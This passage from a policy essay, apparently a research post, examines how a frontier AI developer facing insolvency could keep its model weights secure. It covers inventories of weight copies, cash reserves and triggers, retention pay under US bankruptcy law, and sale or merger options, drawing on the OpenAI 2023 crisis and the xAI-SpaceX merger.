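| Critical services | Security of the weights, logging, misuse filters, incident response, and any older models these rely on | Switch off a copy of everything else and see what breaks |
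| Contracts at risk on insolvency | Hosting, storage of encryption keys and logs, login systems, outside testers | Read the termination clauses and restore the logs at a second provider |
| Map of computer systems | List of every copy of the weights | Search for a copy that is missing from the list |
| Key personnel | Named safety-critical staff, each with a deputy | Run an incident drill without the named person |
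| Estimate of cash needed after filing | Safe-operation reserve | Compare the estimate with a month of real bills |
| Triggers and playbooks | The cash level at which the board must start a sale | Rehearse the decision with the directors |
| Room of documents for buyers | Safety records, in fuller versions for serious bidders | Produce a sample within a week |

The list of model copies has no close equivalent in banking. A forgotten copy of a dangerous model is as capable as the one in service, and probably nobody is watching it. For each copy, the list should give the model version, the account and location that hold it, who can read it, who holds the encryption key and when somebody last checked it. It would cover backups, unfinished training runs, researchers' test versions, versions without safeguards, and copies on the cloud platforms that resell the model.

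Staff writing such a list from memory would miss some copies, just as Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the contractor platforms where the company's filters were off. Software should therefore build the list from storage records, and somebody should regularly look for copies the software missed. Banks file their resolution plans every two or three years, but a developer's list could be out of date within days. Only a few people should see the whole list, because it would show thieves where to find the copies. Someone outside the company should hold a sealed copy of the list for a future trustee.

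Creditors also have a reason to want this list. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* notes that weights are commonly protected, if at all, as trade secrets. A trade secret loses its protection once it becomes public, so a leak would destroy much of the weights' value to creditors as well as endanger the public. Lawyers writing for the American Bankruptcy Institute likewise want checks before an AI bankruptcy sale to cover who owns the infrastructure and how secure it is.

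A developer usually has one large account with each cloud provider, so a provider disputing a billion-dollar training bill could also cut off the storage that holds the weights and logs. The developer could negotiate a small separate contract for storage, keys and monitoring that requires the provider to continue these services for, say, 90 days after a missed payment. Providers should agree fairly easily if a reserve guarantees the bill.

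### What safety policies and laws require

As of December 2025, developers' own safety policies did not call for a plan for the developer's insolvency. METR identified nine elements shared by the policies of twelve developers, and none of them is such a plan. Nine policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but these apply when dangerous capabilities arrive before the protections are ready. A developer that could no longer pay for its protections would arguably be in the same position and should halt too, though it would still need money to guard the model.

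California's recent SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but does not require them to plan for running out of money. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do not appear to require this either. OpenAI wants Congress to write these and other state measures into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

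*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the broader criticism that these policies "implicitly assume that preventative measures will succeed". Mengesha attributes this to incentives, since the company bears the cost of preparing for failure while everyone benefits, and managers prefer vague commitments that leave them room to bargain.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies say in advance what they would do in given scenarios. They might also put up bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. Mengesha's scenarios are accidents and misuse, but insolvency would fit the same format. Suppose a developer expects its cloud provider to store the weights for 90 days without payment, while the provider plans to suspend the account after 30.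 A registry would reveal the conflict while both companies still had time to fix it.

### How large a reserve, and when to act

The safe-operation reserve pays for guarding the models until somebody transfers them or shuts them down. The following calculation uses invented figures for an imaginary developer.

Suppose 150 safety-critical staff cost $1 million each a year, or $12.5 million a month in total, and secure storage, monitoring and minimal computing cost another $20 million a month. Nine months of these costs come to $292.5 million. A further $75 million in retention pay, to keep the staff from leaving, brings the reserve to $367.5 million. If the developer uses up $1 billion of cash a month, the reserve equals about eleven days of spending.

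The board should act when the company's cash falls to the reserve plus what it will spend while it looks for a buyer. If the sale takes three months at full spending, that is $3 billion plus the $367.5 million reserve, or about $3.37 billion. A developer that starts with $10 billion reaches this trigger after 6.6 months.

Each row below changes the original assumptions in one respect.

| Change | Reserve | Trigger | Months until trigger |
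|---|---|---|---|
| None | $367.5 million | $3.37 billion | 6.6 |
| Safe operation lasts 18 months | $660 million | $3.66 billion | 6.3 |
| Twice as many staff, twice the retention pay | $555 million | $3.56 billion | 6.4 |
| Public service stays open at a net cost of $200 million a month | $2.17 billion | $5.17 billion | 4.8 |
| Sale takes six months | $367.5 million | $6.37 billion | 3.6 |
| Spending halves once the sale starts | $367.5 million | $1.87 billion | 8.1 |
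| Company uses $2 billion a month throughout | $367.5 million | $6.37 billion | 1.8 |

Doubling the period of safe operation brings the trigger forward by only about nine days, while doubling the length of the sale brings it forward by three months. A board worried about acting too early would therefore gain more from preparing a faster sale, or from negotiating contracts that let it cut spending, than from saving money on the safety team. Keeping the service open would require a larger reserve only if the service lost money.

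The spending rate matters even more for the largest companies. OpenAI expects to burn $3.75 billion a month in 2026. At that rate, $367.5 million would last about three days, and a three-month search for a buyer would use up more than $11 billion.

These sums assume that spending stays steady during the sale, which is optimistic. If news of the sale drives customers away and cash use rises to $1.5 billion a month, the $3 billion set aside for a three-month process will run out after two months. Directors would then be tempted to spend the reserve on finishing the negotiations. Banks face a similar problem, and the guidance for them is to forecast both their peak funding needs and the minimum they need to keep operating.

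Acting at the trigger also carries a risk. A company with more than $3 billion in the bank might still find an investor, but publicly announcing that it had reached its danger level could scare that investor off. The bank guidance addresses this by separating an early period of stress from the later run-up to bankruptcy. The imaginary developer could also act in two stages. At $5 billion its board might privately update the list of copies and sound out buyers, and at $3.37 billion it would have to open a formal sale.

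### The first steps in distress

Once the developer reaches its trigger, or misses it and runs short of cash anyway, it has to secure the models. Protecting the weights comes first because nobody can recall a stolen copy, and the measures that reduce revenue come later. A prepared company could start all five steps below within a few days. No frontier developer has been through this, so the warning signs are largely inferred from how the systems work.

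The first step is to restrict access to the weights. Engineers can block new copies, close accounts that don't currently need the weights, and require two people to approve any transfer out of storage. They should start with unreleased models, because no customer depends on them and their protections may be unfinished.

Hasty restrictions can also do damage. If the company closes an account that the misuse filter needs, the filter may stop working without an obvious error, and the first sign could be a sudden drop in blocked requests. If the only remaining holder of an encryption key resigns, the company may lose access to its own models. Frequent requests for emergency exceptions would suggest that the new rules do not match how people work.

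Staff will start looking for other jobs when rumours of financial trouble begin, and a few may take weights or training code with them. The company should close each leaver's accounts on their last day, collect their devices and check what they copied in the preceding weeks. Large transfers at odd hours and logins by former employees are obvious warning signs. Gaps in the logs are more worrying, because the people who run the monitoring may also be leaving and know where it is weak. An outside security firm, paid in advance, could keep a second set of logs that no employee can alter.

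Such checks will not catch everything. Anthropic learned only from an outsider that its contractors had used an API key without authorisation. Very intrusive checks could also drive away the staff the company most needs to keep.

The company must then keep its hosting paid. It should rank its bills by what would stop if they went unpaid, with storage, encryption keys, logs and login systems at the top. These bills are easy to overlook because they are small compared with the cost of training. A finance team trying to save cash may delay every invoice by 60 days, or the provider's warnings may go to an employee who left last month. Overdue notices and reduced credit limits are early signs of missed payments, and gaps in the logs are a late one.

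Paying in advance for future storage is generally safer than clearing arrears, because creditors can sometimes recover payments a company made on old debts shortly before bankruptcy. A bankruptcy filing would pause most creditors' collection efforts, but the company has to keep its monitoring running until then.

Once the weights are guarded and the bills are covered, the developer can cut back its services, starting with the riskiest. It should offer fewer services as its safety team shrinks, because fewer people will be left to monitor them. It would first end access to models with reduced safeguards, then close services that let customers retrain a model or give it wide freedom to act online. An ordinary chat service with working filters can stay open longer, and its revenue helps cover the developer's other costs.

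This step is the most likely to meet resistance inside the company, because some risky services may earn a lot of money. Sales staff may ask for exceptions for large customers, and if the number of exceptions keeps rising, the policy is failing. The company could also cut too much. Some partners with special access use the models to find and repair security flaws, and they need time to find replacements. Before retiring a model, engineers also have to check that no safeguard depends on it. Fable 5's filters, for example, depend on Opus 4.8.

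Finally, the developer should notify the authorities, within days but after the other steps, because officials will want to know what it has already secured. A useful notice would cover how many copies of the weights exist, who controls them, which safeguards are still running and how long the money will last. No US agency is specifically responsible for receiving such a notice, so the developer would have to choose among the government institutes that test its models, law enforcement and state officials. If it has never discussed insolvency with any of them, the notice may sit unread or reach someone with no power to act.

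Companies will be tempted to delay telling officials about financial trouble, because a leak could make customers and suppliers leave quickly. But a company has waited too long if officials first hear of the problem from a journalist. A bank's playbook sets out in advance how the bank will communicate with the authorities. A developer could similarly agree on a named contact and a confidential channel while it is still healthy.

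### Who could pay for the reserve

The simplest source of money is the developer itself, while it is rich. A reserve of $367.5 million is less than 0.4% of the cash Anthropic held at the end of September 2026. Protecting the reserve is harder than setting it aside, because executives who cannot meet a payroll may spend it, and a lender with a claim on all the company's assets could claim it too. A developer could place the money, the encryption keys and the small hosting contracts in a separate subsidiary or trust, much as the banks plan to keep their subsidiaries open while the parent goes bankrupt.

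Creditors might challenge such an arrangement. The guidance on GovInfo warns banks that if a parent supports its subsidiaries before filing for bankruptcy, creditors may try to reverse that support as a fraudulent transfer or an unfair preference for one creditor over others. The agencies suggest that banks consider placing the money in the subsidiaries beforehand, or signing a binding agreement that has clear triggers and is backed by collateral. A developer that funded its reserve years before any crisis would be in a much stronger position than one that moved $367.5 million the week before it filed.

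Lenders and cloud providers could also require a reserve in their contracts. They would benefit, because weights that stay secret keep their resale value. However, their interest would fade if no buyer appeared, which is when the models might need guarding longest.

A third possibility is an industry fund to which every frontier developer contributes. The FDIC's insurance fund works this way, and in June 2026 the agency proposed adjusting premiums for banks that can quickly assemble documents for a buyer and open their systems to the FDIC. An AI fund could similarly charge a developer less if its list of model copies had passed an outside test. The fund would have to collect the money in advance, because a fall in investment could leave several developers short of cash at the same time.

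Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, goes further and proposes that if an AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman bases the proposal on the state guaranty associations that pay claims when an insurer fails.

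The proposal covers damages and would not directly pay for a wind-down, but it would give healthy developers a reason to pay for one. Suppose a failed developer's poorly guarded model helps someone cause $50 billion of damage, and the estate can pay only $2 billion. The other developers would owe the remaining $48 billion. They would therefore benefit from spending $367.5 million to guard the model if doing so lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Without shared liability, the victims would bear that loss and the other developers would not have this reason to pay.

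An obvious objection is that a company may take more risks if others will pay for the consequences (moral hazard). Friedman answers that the others need not pay until the responsible company has exhausted its own means, but warns that a bankrupt company's talent and assets might then pass to less scrupulous owners, including foreign competitors. One alternative is for the others to cover costs above a fixed sum and treat the money as a loan to the responsible company. A company that was already insolvent would be unlikely to repay the loan, so requiring it to exhaust its own means first is probably the only realistic option in the cases that matter here.

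The formula is a weaker point because it uses computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size better than its caution. A cautious large developer could therefore owe more than a reckless small one. The scheme would also depend on courts finding the first company liable, and it would be hard to enforce against developers abroad. As with any fund that collects only after a disaster, several developers might be short of money when they had to pay.

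Friedman expects shared liability to make companies monitor one another, and would exempt their safety agreements from antitrust law if necessary. But monitoring a failing rival is awkward because the companies doing it are also its most likely buyers. A competitor that paid to guard the models would learn which ones were worth buying and how desperate the seller was. An independent administrator could hold the security funds and the list of model copies, and show each bidder only what it needed to see.

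## Keeping the safety-critical staff

The hypothetical developer with a $367.5 million reserve can pay 150 people to guard its models, but it still has to choose them and give them a reason to stay while most of their colleagues leave.

### Choosing people by task

To identify its safety-critical staff, the company can start from the tasks that keep a deployed model safe, such as changing a filter's threshold, closing serious alerts and replacing encryption keys. For each task, it looks up who did it, or whose account was used, the last three times. Some of these people will be contractors or a cloud provider's engineers, and they belong on the list of staff too. Rank is a poor guide, because a junior engineer may be the only person who can restart the logging system after a crash, while a vice-president of safety may do none of these tasks.

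Banks often make staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off each year, mainly to expose fraud. A developer that adopted the same rule would learn which tasks stop when one person is away.

The list also goes out of date when the company reorganises, as a dispute about OpenAI in August 2026 illustrates. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July (summarised in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, according to TNW's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

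"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW and ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides therefore describe specialists who each cover one subject, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team.

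OpenAI was not insolvent, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. TNW made a fair case for the change, arguing that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems sooner. The drawback is that no single team sees all the risks together. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached a level the company called critical, so someone could still slow development, though OpenAI has not said who.

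A trustee would need to know which people to keep. If the trustee's list dated from June and gave "the Preparedness team" as the contact for dangerous capabilities, the team's former head would now be doing something else and the specialists might be in several departments. The list should therefore name individuals, and somebody should check it after every reorganisation.

### How many can leave before a task stops

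Suppose eight engineers share the job of answering serious alerts day and night. Two are on call at any time, in week-long shifts, so each engineer is on call one week in four. Google's published guidance for the engineers who keep its services running gives eight as the minimum for this arrangement.

Only three of the eight engineers, however, know how to take the model offline without losing the logs, and one of them must always be on call, so each is on call one week in three. If one resigns, the other two alternate. If a second resigns, the task in effect stops, even though six of the eight engineers remain. The third is then on call permanently, and their first illness or holiday leaves nobody who can shut the model down safely.

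The table shows how likely this is during a three-month sale, assuming that the task needs at least two qualified people and that each decides independently whether to leave.

| People able to do the task | Risk if each has a 20% chance of leaving | Risk if each has a 50% chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 75% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 50% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 19% |

Training two more of the eight engineers would cut the risk from 10.4% to 0.7%. A bonus that halved each person's chance of leaving, from 20% to 10%, would cut it only to 2.8%. Training is also cheaper, but it has to happen while the experienced people are still there and have time to teach.

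The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes people decide independently whether to leave. Friends follow one another, and a rival may hire a whole team at once. When departures are linked, five qualified people in one team give much less protection than the table indicates. At least one deputy should work elsewhere, perhaps in another office or for a security firm on retainer. The board could also add a headcount trigger and act when only three people qualified for any task remain.

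### What pulls people away

Frontier developers pay much of their staff's compensation in shares. Shareholders come last in a bankruptcy and usually get nothing, so employees can lose most of their expected pay while their salaries still arrive on time. Hallard expects those who joined for the money to start looking for other jobs at that point.

Cash will not retain everyone either. Hallard writes that a surprising share of core researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and care more about the mission and the work than about money. In Hallard's scenario of government coercion, senior alignment researchers leave first, because they have strong convictions and can afford to act on them. In an insolvency, those convictions might persuade some of them to stay, if they trust whoever is in charge.

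Rivals are quick to recruit from a developer in trouble. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described the heads of Microsoft and Salesforce pursuing OpenAI's staff three days after its board dismissed Sam Altman. A Californian developer can do little to stop this. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions. One exception lets a person who sells their stake in a business promise not to compete with the buyer, which might bind a founder but would rarely apply to an ordinary engineer. Trade-secret law still forbids departing staff to take the weights or the code, but it does not oblige anyone to stay and look after them.

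Staff on work visas also face a deadline. Hallard notes that the labs employ a meaningful share of people on visas such as the H-1B, for specialist occupations, and the O-1, for people of extraordinary ability. Under federal immigration regulations (8 CFR 214.1(l)(2)), they generally have up to 60 days after losing their jobs, or until their authorised stay ends if that is sooner, to find a new sponsor, apply for another status or leave the country. They may not work during that time without separate permission. Someone laid off at the start of a three-month sale would run out of time a month before it closed.

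A failing developer should therefore keep its safety-critical visa holders on the payroll until a buyer is ready to employ them. It cannot simply lay them off and rehire them as freelance consultants. The sale contract should also state that the buyer takes over the developer's immigration obligations, because US law generally lets H-1B workers keep working without a new petition when a successor company does so and their terms of employment stay the same.

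### The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal power to do so, and the company they controlled still held the weights and code. The events that followed are the best evidence so far of how useful that control is without the staff.

By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Others counted 745 signatories. In the letter, quoted by Gulf News, the employees wrote that Microsoft had promised a position to everyone at OpenAI. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed it.

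According to NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit*, witnesses in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI testified in 2026 that by the morning after the dismissal, Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to employ the staff and buy their OpenAI shares, and one co-founder estimated the cost at about $25 billion. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged offering up to $29 billion. Divided evenly among 770 employees, these sums would be $32 million to $38 million each, though the founders' stakes were much larger than the average.

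Nadella also testified that he had been "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, said the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

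Sutskever confirmed that the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*. He was "not excited" about the idea, and Anthropic's chief executive declined to pursue it. Five days after his dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him had left. Sutskever testified that he voted to reinstate Altman because he did not want the company destroyed.

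The board lost the dispute even though it controlled the models throughout. If everyone who signed the letter had left, 23 people would have remained to run ChatGPT and its safeguards. Any buyer the directors chose would also have had to win over the staff. Otherwise it would have received little more than the files.

The crisis was only a partial test, however. The letter was a threat, and nobody knows how many employees would have left. OpenAI was also thriving, its employees held valuable shares, and Microsoft had offered to hire them all. In an insolvency the shares would probably be worthless, so a rival could hire the staff without spending $25 billion to buy them out. The staff might also scatter among a dozen employers, which would be worse for safety than a mass move to Microsoft that kept the teams together. And the employees were defending a chief executive, a company and their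 own shares, so their revolt is weak evidence of whether they would stay to guard models that no longer earned anything.

### Retention pay and the limits on it

The obvious way to keep safety-critical staff is to offer them a cash bonus for staying until a fixed date. Before a bankruptcy filing, the board can generally grant one as it sees fit. After the filing, the company needs a judge's approval, which US law makes very hard to get for bonuses to insiders, including directors, officers and anyone else who controls the company.

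Section 503(c) of the Bankruptcy Code, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, allows a payment to make an insider stay only if three conditions hold:

- The person has a genuine job offer from another business at the same pay or better.
- The person's services are essential to the survival of the business.
- The payment is no more than ten times the average similar payment to non-management employees that year. If they received none, the limit is 25% of any similar payment the insider received the year before.

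The cap is the smallest of these problems for an AI developer. The imaginary developer's $75 million of retention pay is $500,000 for each of its 150 people. If they are all non-managers, the company could pay an insider up to $5 million. The first condition is a bigger problem because it makes people look for other jobs just when the company needs them. Lawyers and academics interviewed for GAO's *Bankruptcy* (2021) doubted that an executive with an offer from a healthy company would stay at a bankrupt one.

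The second condition fits AI worst. If the developer is closing down, nobody is essential to the survival of the business. An officer who is essential to keeping stolen weights off the internet does not obviously qualify. A lawyer could argue that the weights are most of what the business has left, but the section does not mention danger to the public.

The rules for everyone else are much looser. Section 503(c) requires only that a bonus outside the ordinary course of business be "justified by the facts and circumstances of the case". Courts consider factors such as the cost relative to the company's assets, industry practice and whether the plan will keep people for as long as the company needs them. GAO studied about 7,300 companies that filed for Chapter 11 in fiscal year 2020 and found that 57 asked to pay retention bonuses to non-executives. Courts approved 54 of those plans. None of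 the companies asked to pay retention bonuses to executives.

Even so, an AI developer's request would look extraordinary. The average bonus in those plans was $22,822, and the largest, $233,282, was less than half of what the hypothetical developer wants to pay each person. The developer would need evidence of what rivals offer, and creditors would probably object.

The developer would also have to show that its safety staff are not insiders, which their titles could make difficult. *In re Fieldstone Mortgage Co* (2010) recounts that a bankruptcy judge in 2008 approved retention payments to employees who headed a mortgage lender's departments, including one who ran its computing systems and firewalls. A higher court reversed that decision because the board had appointed these employees and the company's own filings listed them as officers, and in 2010 the bankruptcy court refused the payments.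 A developer whose board formally appoints its heads of security and safeguards may face the same problem. Changing their titles just before bankruptcy would invite suspicion, so the company should decide early which of them really need to be officers.

Companies often try to get round the ban by paying insiders for reaching targets instead of for staying. Judges check whether the targets are meaningful. In *Memorandum Decision Denying Debtors’ Motion to Implement a Key Employee Incentive Plan*, Bernstein refused such a plan for insiders in 2012 because the minimum target was so low that the plan amounted to retention pay, although he approved the same company's plan for other staff. A developer could set meaningful targets, such as accounting for every copy of the weights or training a deputy who then passes a drill alone. It should avoid paying for a quarter without incidents, because that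 gives people a reason to hide incidents.

The other way around the ban is to pay bonuses before filing for bankruptcy. GAO found 42 companies that gave 223 executives about $165 million in retention bonuses between five months and two days before filing. Creditors can try to recover such payments as fraudulent transfers, but two lawyers told GAO that no such attempt had succeeded in a high-profile case. GAO recommended that Congress put these bonuses under court supervision.

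Paying ordinary staff early has a different weakness, because they can take the money and leave. Since January 2026, California has restricted contracts that make workers repay their employer when they quit. There is an exception for some signing bonuses, but it does not clearly cover bonuses paid later in a job. Paying at the end of the period avoids this problem, but staff then have to believe that the money will still be there. If the company files for bankruptcy, an unpaid bonus becomes a claim on the estate unless the court lets the company pay it. A trust funded years earlier would make the promise more credible.

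### Whether it rewards the people who caused the failure

Many people will find these bonuses offensive, because a few employees receive $500,000 each for staying while creditors lose money and most employees lose their jobs. Congress passed section 503(c) in 2005 because executives had been collecting such payments at companies they had led into bankruptcy. Several of GAO's interviewees thought the standard for approving these payments should stay high. They pointed out that executives can press the board for a bonus before a filing, because the board depends on their advice about whether and when to file.

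That is a good argument against paying executives to stay, but a weak one against paying the on-call engineer, who did not sign the computing contracts or set the growth targets. Choosing people by task helps because most of those who made the decisions that caused the failure will not be on the list. The difficult cases are people on the list who share the blame, such as a security chief who ignored warnings and is now the only person who knows where the gaps are. The company may have to pay that person, but for completing a handover rather than for each month in the job.

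Retention pay may also benefit creditors, because the weights are worth much less after a leak. A lender who expects to recover $5 billion from selling the weights would gain from $75 million of retention pay if the pay reduced the chance of a total loss by more than 1.5 percentage points. If no buyer appears, the money should come from the reserve or a government instead.

Retention pay also rewards people for being irreplaceable. An engineer who will earn a large bonus for being the only person left who can shut down a model has a reason not to train a deputy. The company can reverse this incentive by paying part of the bonus when the deputy passes the drill, and by promising that nobody will lose their bonus for training a successor.

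### Handovers and help for the buyer

Some safety-critical staff will leave whatever they are offered, so each of them should hand over their work in a form others can use. A useful handover takes three sessions. In the first, the expert records their screen while doing the task and explains each decision aloud, including which alarms they ignore and why. In the second, the deputy does the task while the expert watches. In the third, the deputy does it alone from the recording, with the expert unreachable. The third session matters most because it shows what the recording left out.

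A team could record its main tasks in a few weeks, and a model could later search the transcripts. But a recording shows only the problems that came up on the day it was made. It may also show a thief how to get past the alarms, so it needs almost as much protection as the model weights.

The developer can also sign contracts under which departing staff agree to help a buyer for a fixed period, for example ten hours a week for 90 days plus emergencies. Their new employers must agree in advance. A rival lab may refuse, or may agree only if its lawyers can limit what its new engineer sees. Engineers will want protection from lawsuits over advice they give about a system they no longer control. Visa holders may be unable to take part because their permission to work is usually tied to one employer.

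Consulting contracts are also hard to enforce. California courts will not order someone to perform personal services, so if an expert stops responding, the buyer can at most sue for damages, months after the incident. If the developer hires consultants after filing for bankruptcy, section 503(c) covers their pay as well, and the court can refuse any pay that the circumstances do not justify. The contracts work best for questions that can wait a day, but to handle alerts in the middle of the night, the buyer needs its own staff or the developer's old team on its payroll.

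### Secondment, and the Soviet precedent

A government institute that already tests frontier models could borrow some of the staff for six months or a year. The staff would keep an income and stay together, and the institute would gain people who understood the models it might have to advise on. This suits people who test for dangerous capabilities better than those who respond to alerts, because responding to alerts requires access to the system being monitored.

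Pay and legal rules would make it hard for governments to take on the developer's staff. Few governments can match a frontier lab's salaries, and a top-up from the developer or its buyer would create a conflict of interest. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the main US law for lending staff to federal agencies, covers state and local governments, universities and non-profit bodies, but not ordinary companies. A US agency would therefore probably have to hire the staff directly or bring them in through a non-profit. Background checks could take longer than the developer's cash lasts, so the parties would need an agreement before the crisis.

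Governments have paid people with dangerous expertise on a large scale before. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons scientists were earning little or nothing, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia created the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which in 1994 began paying weapons scientists to do civilian research at their own institutes. Over two decades, it spent hundreds of millions of dollars and reached tens of thousands of people. The US Department of Energy ran a separate programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, that also tried to find the scientists commercial work.

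The Department of Energy had spent roughly $300 million on its programme by 2007 and claimed to have reached 16,770 scientists, at about $18,000 each. GAO audited the programme that year and found the number misleading. In a sample of 97 projects with about 6,450 scientists, more than half claimed no weapons experience. If the sample was typical, the programme spent over $36,000 per weapons scientist. Officials at 10 of 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes told the auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so the programme may have sustained institutes it was meant to help people leave. GAO could not verify many of the 2,790 private-sector jobs the department said it had helped create, and criticised the department for having no plan to end the programme.

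A survey of 602 Russian scientists, reported by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber in 2005, is more favourable. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so. But the survey measured only what scientists said, and those who won grants may have differed from the others to begin with. Nobody can count the weapons secrets that scientists would have sold without the money, but $36,000 per scientist is cheap if it prevented even a few sales.

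An AI programme could avoid the worst of these mistakes by setting an end date and paying only people who work on a checked list of tasks. But the Soviet scientists stayed for small grants because they had few other offers. Most safety staff from a failed AI developer would have several offers, largely from other US labs, and a grant would not compete with these. The closest parallel to the Soviet scientists is a security engineer on an H-1B visa who knows how a developer protected its weights and has 60 days to find a sponsor while several labs are laying people off. Permission to stay in the US for another six months might help that engineer more than a grant.

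## Selling or merging the developer without a court

The surest way to keep safety-critical staff together is to sell the company while they still work there. A private sale does not need a judge's approval, and the board can look for a buyer before customers and rivals learn that the company is in trouble. However, shareholders and usually lenders must consent, and the buyer must be willing to take on the developer's costs.

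A buyer can purchase the whole developer, a richer parent company can absorb it, or a larger company can hire its key people and license its technology without buying it (a licence-and-hire deal). The table shows where the assets, models and staff normally end up.

| | Purchase of the whole company | Merger into a richer parent | Licence-and-hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay in the company, which has a new owner | Stay in the new subsidiary until the parent moves them | Stay behind, while the larger company gets the right to use a copy |
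| Safeguards | Keep running if staff and suppliers stay | Keep running, then usually merge with the parent's | Depend on whoever remains |
| Staff | Keep their employer but can leave | Keep their jobs, with pay in the parent's shares | The most sought-after leave together |
| Contracts | Continue, unless a change of owner lets the other side withdraw | Continue on the same condition | Stay with the old company |
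| Debts and lawsuits | Stay in the company and lower its price | Stay in the subsidiary unless the parent dissolves it | Stay with the old company, though claimants may also sue the larger one |

### Buying the whole company

The board invites offers, and interested companies sign confidentiality agreements before they see any documents. The preferred bidder signs a letter of intent, which usually doesn't commit either side to completing the deal. The bidder's lawyers and engineers then inspect the developer's contracts, accounts and safety records. If they are satisfied, the two companies sign a binding agreement, shareholders vote and competition authorities review the deal. Finally, the buyer pays for the shares.

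A share sale disturbs the safeguards less than any other private deal. Only the shares change hands, so the developer still owns its weights, employs its staff and owes its debts. The misuse filters, logs and on-call rota can carry on as before.

But the buyer also takes on the developer's bad contracts. Suppose a developer's business would be worth $12 billion without its computing contracts, but it owes $20 billion under contracts it cannot cancel. A sensible buyer would refuse the shares even for free unless suppliers gave up at least 40% of the $20 billion. A developer can therefore sell itself whole only if buyers value the business at more than its commitments or its suppliers join the negotiations.

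Selling a developer can keep its team together for longer than the buyer's promises last. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, and two of DeepMind's three founders were still there ten years later. The founders had also reportedly obtained a promise that Google would not put their technology to military use and would set up an ethics board. Google never said who sat on that board, and in February 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. DeepMind was a healthy company with a rich buyer, and a failing developer would have less power to bargain for its team's future or for such promises.

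Staff can also leave after a deal is announced but before it closes. BetaKit reported that a co-chief executive of Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer, left before its combination with the Canadian developer Cohere.

### xAI's merger into SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired his AI developer, xAI, on 2 February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Profit's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026), and xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each of their own. xAI was not insolvent, but Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described it as having billions of dollars of debt and scant revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. The merger is the closest example so far of a richer company acquiring a frontier developer that needed money.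 But Musk controlled both companies, so xAI did not have to persuade an outside buyer.

The companies used a triangular merger, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. In such a deal, the buyer creates an empty subsidiary, merges it with the developer and pays the developer's shareholders in the buyer's shares. The developer becomes a subsidiary of the buyer and keeps its weights, contracts and debts in its own name.

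The parent has to be very rich. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its share prospectus, the division that contains xAI and the social network X made an operating loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice the satellite internet division's operating profit of $1.19 billion. The group's cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion in three months. SpaceX could afford this because it expected to raise about $74 billion from new shareholders. A parent that could not raise money so easily might have got into financial trouble itself.

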